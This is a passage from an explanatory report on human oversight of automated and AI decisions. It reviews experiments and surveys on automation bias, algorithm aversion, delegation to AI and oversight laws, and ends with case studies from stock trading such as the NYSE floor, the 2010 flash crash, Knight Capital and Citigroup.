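This is a problem for the reassurance because it suggests that people may be satisfied with formal control, or with very little real control. Suppose the insurer's software values a claim at $1,000 and a reviewer can change the figure by up to 5%. The reviewer signs off the payment, but it will be between $950 and $1,050 whatever the reviewer thinks.

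Businesses can use the finding deliberately. *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with two of the researchers, presents giving decision-makers some control as a way to get them to use a model. That can be good advice, since the forecasts in the experiment improved. But a software company could also follow it to sell a system that lets customers feel in charge while they have little influence on the results.

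The experiments don't prove that people are indifferent to how much control they have. Participants who could replace ten estimates had complete control over half of their forecasts, which is substantial. They also could lose at most a $5 bonus, whereas a patient deciding about surgery might care a great deal whether they could reject a plan or only adjust it. The effect isn't specific to machines, since people in a supplementary study also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

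### When people prefer a machine's advice

In other experiments, people were more receptive to advice from a machine than to the same advice from people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Each participant then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm calculated that average.

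Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have changed the guess to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers in the field, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected participants to prefer advice from people.

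People still gave their own first guess slightly more weight than the algorithm's. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Comparing the algorithm with people's own estimates is more relevant to whether the wish to keep control keeps humans in the loop, because a manager who gives up a decision usually has her own opinion about it.

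National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and this made them less accurate. The people with the strongest claim to stay in the decision loop may therefore be the most reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice.

These results conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than they seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiment also tended to choose the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes, and that later papers wrongly cited the experiment as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people want to overrule machines mostly after seeing them make mistakes. If so, people may have little wish to intervene in a system whose mistakes are rare or hard to see.

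### What people say they want from AI

Surveys cover a much wider range of decisions than these experiments, but respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed representative samples of the Swiss population before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision, such as setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. The table shows the average share of respondents who chose each option.

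| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a person always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person decides, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Very few people in either year wanted a human out of the loop, and the share who wanted no AI at all rose by more than seven percentage points. About 40% of respondents in 2023 wanted only people involved in the most serious decisions, such as hiring, diagnosis and prisoner release. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it contributed to the change, but comparing two dates cannot establish that. The answers are also more than three years old.

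Most of these respondents would be the patient or the loan applicant, not the hospital or bank that chooses the software. Their answers are better evidence of demand for laws and for products with human involvement than of what decision-makers want. In the 2023 survey, people with university degrees wanted less human control than people with a mid-level education. If the people who choose such systems are more likely to be graduates, they may want more automation than the public does.

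People seem more willing to hand over their own errands. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 possible uses of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Each respondent considered nine uses, one from each area of life, and said how much of the task AI should do if it could do all of it. In 16.0% of the 2,601 answers, people wanted AI to do none of the task, and in 15.0% they wanted it to do all of it. About 41% of all answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount".

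Preferences varied widely by task. People wanted full automation in 25.3% of answers about communication, such as messages and translation, but in only 10.0% of answers about mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers rejected AI completely.

The researchers also asked people who wanted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly included a right for the person to review, approve or override the AI's work, while 48.0% were requests for the AI to carry out the task itself. One person who wanted oversight asked to "approve and review major changes". The 8.8% figure probably understates the wish for control, because the question did not mention oversight and some people may have taken it for granted. Still, it suggests that oversight isn't the first thing most people think of when they imagine delegating a task.

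Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money. The link with past use could mean that people lose their wish for control as they get used to these systems, or equally that people who like automation were the first to try it. The sample leaned towards such people, since 62% had a positive view of AI and more than half used chatbots at least daily.

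Workers may want more control over their jobs than consumers want over their errands. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought was technically necessary. An employer could see this gap as a reason to consult staff or as an opportunity to cut costs.

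In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants answered questions about the order of events in short videos. All were from one university in Milan, and most were computer science and engineering students. After each video, they looked at an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in it and said what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video. Over 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and check its work in 58.7%, to reject its help in 29.1% and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

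In the 217 trials where participants rated their trust in the AI at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, they still wanted to check its work or do without it 79% of the time. But the share of trials in which they wanted full delegation rose from 12% at a rating of 3 to 42% at a rating of 4. People may therefore check a system much less if their trust in it goes from fairly high to complete.

The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by about 22% with each video, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in trust. At that rate, the odds would more than triple between the first video and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and the data are compatible with a rise as small as 2% per video. Participants might have become more comfortable with the AI, or they might just have been tired.

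### Choices without a bill, a habit or a rival

Participants in Milan who said they would check the AI's work did not have to do it. Chiatti and colleagues note that "verification" could have meant anything from a quick look at one part of a video to working out the whole answer again. The Swiss respondents who wanted a person to make every loan decision did not have to accept a higher interest rate for this. Owens and colleagues did make people pay for control, and their participants mostly stopped buying it when the price rose.

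These studies were also short. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes in Milan and about 80 minutes in Delaware, so neither study can show what happens when someone approves an AI system's actions every working day. The two Swiss surveys were 17 months apart, but they measured opinion in the population rather than how individuals changed with practice. The coding agent records discussed later in this report cover people over hundreds of sessions.

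The participants also had no competitors, unlike the firms in the two-firm game. A student who gave up a dollar to bet on herself didn't risk a rival putting her out of business, and she didn't have to pay for reviewers, better software and salaries from the same budget.

A closer test of whether the wish to keep control keeps humans in the decision loop would have managers pay for human reviewers, compete against a rival that uses none, and have several months to change their minds. It would also have to measure how well the reviewers caught the AI system's mistakes, because people who want to check its work may still miss them.

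## Experiments on whether the person in the loop catches errors

In experiments, people who check a machine's work catch anywhere from about a third to more than nine-tenths of its errors, depending on the task, the person and how the machine presents its advice.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as when the shop's software recommends refusing a valid claim and the clerk refuses it. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. If the software doesn't mark a fraudulent claim as suspicious, the clerk may never look at it closely.

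### Following wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop listening to a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had the model argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation showed how much people still relied on the model.

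When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart.

The model in this experiment argued for wrong answers on purpose, which an ordinary faulty system doesn't do. The questions were also so hard that students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so participants often had no way to recognise a bad argument. Many reviewers at work are in a similar position. For example, a clerk who refuses a refund may never find out whether the customer was honest.

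People also let more errors through when correcting them takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment that found this among 2,784 people who labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer of its mistakes. A shop creates this kind of effort if it asks its clerks for a written reason only when they overrule the software.

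Specialists seem harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The experts must have erred more than 7% of the time when the AI was wrong, because the 560 assessments include those where it was right.

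*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, though no real AI system was used.

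On pictures clear enough to check, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages again include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets had received training in AI and in making high-stakes decisions, but Kahn and colleagues cannot show that the training caused the difference in results. The cadets were also better at the task (77% correct in practice rounds, against 52% for the public), although the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for skill. The cadets also took the test in 2025, and the public took it in 2022.

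Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same test to 9,000 members of the public, all adults. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They had a 25% chance of switching their answer after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people in the middle know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. If they are right, giving a company's reviewers a short introduction to AI could make them check less.

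But these figures count switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task may be sensible to take advice on it, but can't do much to catch the AI's errors.

### Missing what the machine misses

Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission because participants always saw a recommendation before they could change an answer. The best-known measurement of these errors comes from a flight simulator experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

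Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

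Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have checked each one by looking at another part of the screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain why they failed to check it.

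The aid nevertheless raised the students' overall performance from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. A manager who looked only at the total would install it, and would be right on average, but the students would then miss events they almost never missed without it.

The insurer's software makes a $1,000 error in 1% of claims, and each review costs $3. A reviewer who followed 65% of wrong recommendations, as the students did, would prevent $3.50 of harm per claim, barely more than the cost of the review. A reviewer who followed only 8%, roughly the cadets' rate, would prevent about $9.

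Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both kinds of error in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attributed the errors largely to people monitoring a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. They found the problem in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

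### Why supervision gets harder with practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can become worse supervisors as they get used to a system. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. This usually means watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

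Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people remember only if they use it often. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has been watching an automatic system may lack all of this when an alarm sounds, and the job is then harder than usual because something has already gone wrong.

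Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

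Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's argument implies that early success with human oversight could be misleading, because the first people to supervise an automated system usually learned the work by doing it themselves. A clerk who has judged refunds for ten years may supervise the software well, but a successor who has only ever approved its recommendations may not. The same concern applies to pilots' manual flying. Short experiments cannot test this implication, and Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills decline.

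She also knew of a plant where the operators wanted control enough to switch the process to manual at night unless managers, who wanted it automated, were there to stop them.

### Whether a person improves the machine's decisions

A reviewer can catch the machine's errors but can also overrule it when it is right. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

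The same researchers' earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a similar loss of 0.23 in studies of mostly older kinds of AI. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better.

This result counts against the expectation that the profit motive will keep people in the loop as AI improves. But "the better of the two" is a demanding standard, since a firm may not know in advance which is better. Results also varied widely between studies. AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

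These averages also don't measure control, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis makes the results worse but still influences them. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials. But they counted everyone who didn't switch as rejecting it, which may include people who already agreed with the advice.

### Laws that require an overseer

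Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The policies can therefore do harm by letting an agency adopt a faulty or controversial tool on the grounds that a person will correct it, and by letting the agency and its supplier blame that person when the tool fails.

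If an agency's software makes 100 serious errors and an official catches 35, those 35 people are better off than they would be with no check. But if the agency would have rejected the software without the promise of oversight, Green argues, the official's presence helped to cause the other 65 errors. The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would have done instead and how many errors its staff made before adopting the software.

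Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the decision. This would require agencies to show how often the people overseeing an algorithm catch its errors.

### What helps people catch more

Some measures do help, so it is possible to pass Green's test. Skitka and colleagues ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. One group learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that this training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The reduction in errors of commission is a better result than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion would suggest. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as individuals did.

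Holding people responsible is less reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, so a pilot's own sense of responsibility may matter more than the threat of blame. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing instrument readings that had not been there. An employer who asks reviewers whether they checked something may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

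A more promising method is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws, cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The pathologists and cadets worked this way, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice better than the students in the first simulator experiment. But a reviewer who decides first has to do the whole task, so the employer saves little labour. According to the same summary, explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, and they help mainly when checking an answer is easier than working it out.

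Giving people more time may help less than expected. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts abandoned correct judgments about equally often with and without time pressure, although their estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry.

Reviewers could also handle fewer, better-chosen cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause. If software chooses which cases a person sees, the person will never see the errors it fails to flag. An insurer could reduce this problem by also sending reviewers a random sample of ordinary claims, which would give them some of the routine practice that Bainbridge thought they needed.

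The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that feedback could do more than any of this, since participants who learned the right answers followed the always-wrong adviser less than half as often. An employer could investigate a sample of past decisions and tell reviewers which ones were wrong. Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control, or simulator training if the employer wouldn't accept that. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A company that automated to save money may be reluctant to spend that much.

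### What the EU's AI Act asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

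The amendment that postponed these duties came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. The European Parliament gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products under EU safety law. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment did not change the oversight duties for stand-alone systems.

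Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because people in the second simulator experiment who knew about the bias still missed what the machine missed. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a company could comply without measuring that share.

A stricter provision covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Skitka's pairs, by contrast, sat together and shared the monitoring, so their failure to outperform individuals doesn't show that two independent checks would fail.

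### What laboratory tasks leave out

The machines in these experiments made far more errors than most employers would tolerate, and about half of the recommendations in the aircraft test were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers of a good system may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than people in a laboratory do. If the insurer's software improved from a 1% error rate to 0.1% and its reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 30%, each review would prevent $0.30 of harm instead of $5.

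The stakes were also low. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks, while a real mistake about an aircraft could kill people. Professionals can still be misled, though higher stakes might make them more careful. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

The first simulator experiment lasted just over an hour, not counting practice and breaks, and the cadets typically finished theirs in 12 minutes. Someone who works with the same system for years might learn where it tends to fail, or might stop checking its output. Participants could also overrule the machine without holding up a queue or annoying a supervisor. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could instruct its personnel, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its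 accuracy warrants. An operator who followed a wrong recommendation would then be obeying orders, and better training in how to check recommendations would not help.

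## Stock trading: competition on speed

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most trades in the shares listed there. Three years later, about three-quarters of the trading in those shares took place elsewhere, mostly on automated systems, and the NYSE completed small orders in under a second.

### From the trading floor to the server

Specialists and floor brokers ran the trading floor. Each specialist was responsible for the market in certain shares, which meant quoting prices, matching buyers with sellers and keeping trading orderly. Floor brokers worked for customers such as investment funds, and tried to get them a good price by dealing with the specialist or bidding against other brokers. Investors decided what to buy, but people on the floor were in the loop because they carried out the orders.

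A US rule helped to keep those people there. It stopped brokers from "trading through" a better price on another exchange, which means ignoring it and trading at a worse one. Suppose someone on the floor offered shares at $20.00 and an electronic market offered them at $20.01. A buyer willing to pay the extra cent for an instant trade had to try the floor first and wait for a person to respond, by which time the offer might have gone.

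The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended this protection for manual quotes in Regulation NMS, a set of rules it adopted in 2005. Electronic markets could then ignore any price on the floor that a computer couldn't accept immediately. In October 2006 the NYSE began to offer fully automated trading at its quoted prices. The SEC (2010) later described the rule change as an important impetus for this, and published figures on what happened to trading in NYSE-listed shares:

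| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time the NYSE took to complete a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day on all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The first two rows compare January 2005 with October 2009, and the others compare all of 2005 with the first ten months of 2009. In a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades is about 940 a second. No trading floor could handle that many by hand, although many of them happened only because computers had made small trades cheap.

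Even 0.7 seconds was slow by then. Some exchanges had cut their response times to less than a thousandth of a second, and many let customers put their computers close to the exchange's.

### Did anyone choose to give up control?

Trading could move away from human handling without anyone deciding that it should. The SEC decided that slow quotes no longer deserved protection, and nearly everyone who commented on the old rule thought it was seriously outdated. The NYSE chose to offer automatic trading, and brokers and investors chose, for each order, where they would get the best service.

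The NYSE was like the firm in the two-firm game that keeps its people while its rival automates. It then automated too, but by 2009 it had only a quarter of the trading. The SEC's figures don't show how much business it lost before October 2006 and how much afterwards, so we can't tell whether automating sooner would have helped.

The NYSE's market share fell partly because customers left and partly because trading grew on other markets. Multiplying its market share by the total volume suggests that the NYSE handled roughly 1.7 billion of these shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009, while trading on other markets grew about tenfold, from 0.4 billion to 4.4 billion. Much of the new business came from firms that use fast computers to place and cancel huge numbers of orders and had never needed a trading floor.

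The NYSE's owner kept some of that business through NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange it also ran. In September 2009, Arca handled 13.2% of all US share trading, compared with 14.7% for the NYSE itself. Specialists and brokers lost the most, and they were operators rather than decision-makers.

Investors may even have gained control from automatic trading. An investor who sent an order to the floor depended on the speed and judgment of people with their own interests, and an automatic trade at the displayed price reduced that dependence. This makes the NYSE an awkward test of the claim that the wish for control keeps humans in the loop, because investors who wanted control of their orders were often better off without a human handling them.

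Exchange managers have also said that the choice to keep a trading floor belongs to their customers. A Reuters report, *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (McCrank, 2020), quotes Ed Tilly, then chief executive of Cboe, which ran an options trading floor. Tilly said that once customers no longer found the floor useful, "the electronic solution will close the trading floor, not Cboe". A manager who takes this view might like having people on the floor, but won't keep them there against customers' wishes.

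The NYSE kept its trading floor, but software now does much of the work of its specialists, who are now called designated market makers. The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor Due to COVID-19* (2020), and about 80% of the exchange's trading was electronic just before the pandemic. Across the US stock market, SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* put the share of trading with a "human touch" at only 1% to 2%.

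### What happened when the floor closed

The pandemic gave researchers a chance to test whether the remaining people were useful. On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. Earlier closures, such as those after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how trading in NYSE shares changed when the floor closed, and subtracted the change in similar shares on Nasdaq, where trading was already fully electronic. They did this because share prices were swinging wildly, so simply comparing the weeks before and after the closure would prove little. If pricing errors had grown by 10% on the NYSE and by 6% on Nasdaq, for example,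 they would have attributed the extra four percentage points to the closure.

They found that the closure made trading in NYSE shares worse. The gap between buying and selling prices, a cost to investors, widened. Pricing errors, which measure how far prices stray from a share's estimated value, rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the largest effects around the auctions that open and close the trading day. Setting a price is most complicated then, so people may have more to add.

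Brogaard and colleagues also compared two partial reopenings of the floor and concluded that people pass on useful information in person that algorithms lack. Roesch added that a customer can give a floor broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

The study is good evidence that the floor had some value, but it compares a market with a floor to one without, not people to machines. The market makers kept working from elsewhere during the closure, so trading on the exchange still involved some human judgment. The method also assumes that NYSE and Nasdaq shares would have changed by similar amounts without the closure, which is less certain in a month when the pandemic hit some industries much more than others.

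Another study of the same closure, Hu and Murphy's *Vestigial Tails?* (2020), found that the floor made the closing auction worse. This auction sets each share's official closing price and accounts for over 10% of trading. Before it takes place, the exchange publishes a provisional price and the number of shares matched so far. With the floor closed, the gap between the provisional price at 3:55pm and the final price shrank by about 31%. The exchange had matched 84% of the final volume by then, up from 56%. These improvements were relative to Nasdaq, and they disappeared when floor brokers returned in May.

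Hu and Murphy blame the rules more than the brokers. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50pm, but floor brokers could add or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4:00pm close. The published figures did not include the brokers' orders until 3:55pm, so other traders had to guess what the brokers would do.

Other evidence suggests that closing the trading floors had little effect either way. CME, the largest futures exchange, had done about 10% of its business on trading floors and said closing them barely affected trading. The NYSE lost little market share while its floor was shut. Cboe, however, heard from customers who couldn't complete their riskiest and most complex options trades electronically.

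The NYSE's research, published during the closure, found that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with Nasdaq, because the exchange had an interest in the result and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the study compared a period of record price falls with a period of recovery.

The floor seems to have been modestly useful for some trades, but it had still declined for decades. More accurate prices help everyone who trades a share, including on other exchanges, while only the investor who uses the floor bears any delay. Each investor can therefore have a good reason to choose a faster market even if all of them would be better off with more people on the floor. The study can't show that this was true in 2005, though, because the few hundred brokers still there in 2020 were probably doing the work where people were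 most useful.

NYSE managers said they valued the people on the trading floor. In Quartz's *New York Stock Exchange shuts floor as coronavirus spreads*, one executive called closing the floor a hard decision because "the market quality from human intervention is unparalleled". But the exchange also had a commercial reason to keep its floor brokers. Hu and Murphy estimate that it earned an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018 from the higher fees on the brokers' special closing orders. We can't tell how many brokers the NYSE would have kept without that income.

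### The flash crash of May 2010

As trading got faster, people had less time to notice and stop mistakes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators traced its start to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, based on the S&P 500 share index.

The trader could have sold the contracts as a single block, given them to a broker to manage, or handled the sale personally. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader instead used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If other traders responded to the falling price by trading more, the algorithm sold faster. A person would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but nobody had to approve each sale.

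FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32pm and 2:45pm. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. After the pause, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51pm, while the price was rising.

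Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a price is falling, and nobody at CME had to decide to stop trading. The people who had designed the pause earlier had the real control over it. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but a committee advising the regulators thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee's members warned, however, that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

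In June 2010 the SEC approved similar safeguards, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. The original version stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A five-minute pause gives people some time to find out what is wrong.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

Circuit breakers protect markets, but a firm with faulty software can lose a lot of money without triggering one. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges.

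The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains the fault. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that ran the program. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the function kept sending trades to the market because it could no longer detect that the orders were complete.

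In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. It left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. The loss averaged roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran.

Knight had people on the loop, and they had some warning. From 8:01am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

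Senior staff also saw many unexpected shares building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show each account's limit, so they had to know the limits by heart. The account that held most of the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight had no set procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the program kept trading.

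These people had formal control over the program but too little information to use that control in time. A better-designed screen would have helped, but at 1,500 trades a second even a quick human response would have been expensive. An automatic limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls that prevent mistaken orders and keep trading within preset financial limits. It also required each broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls complied with the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm.

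Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that careless automation is bad business fits this case well, since Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake. But the risk of such a loss had not been enough to make Knight install the controls beforehand. The remedy was also to add more automation rather than have a person approve each order.

### Citigroup in May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The order had human approval.

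The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sequence of events:

1. **08:54.** A tool that the trader could have used to prepare the order wasn't working, so the trader typed it directly into the order system. The trader put 58 million in the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684.
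2. The trader checked the total value before continuing. A data feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected for a sale. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.
3. **08:56.** A single window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden without scrolling through the rest.
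4. Automatic limits cancelled $248 billion of the order. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
5. Further controls blocked another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, and automatic checks then suspended orders worth $163 billion.
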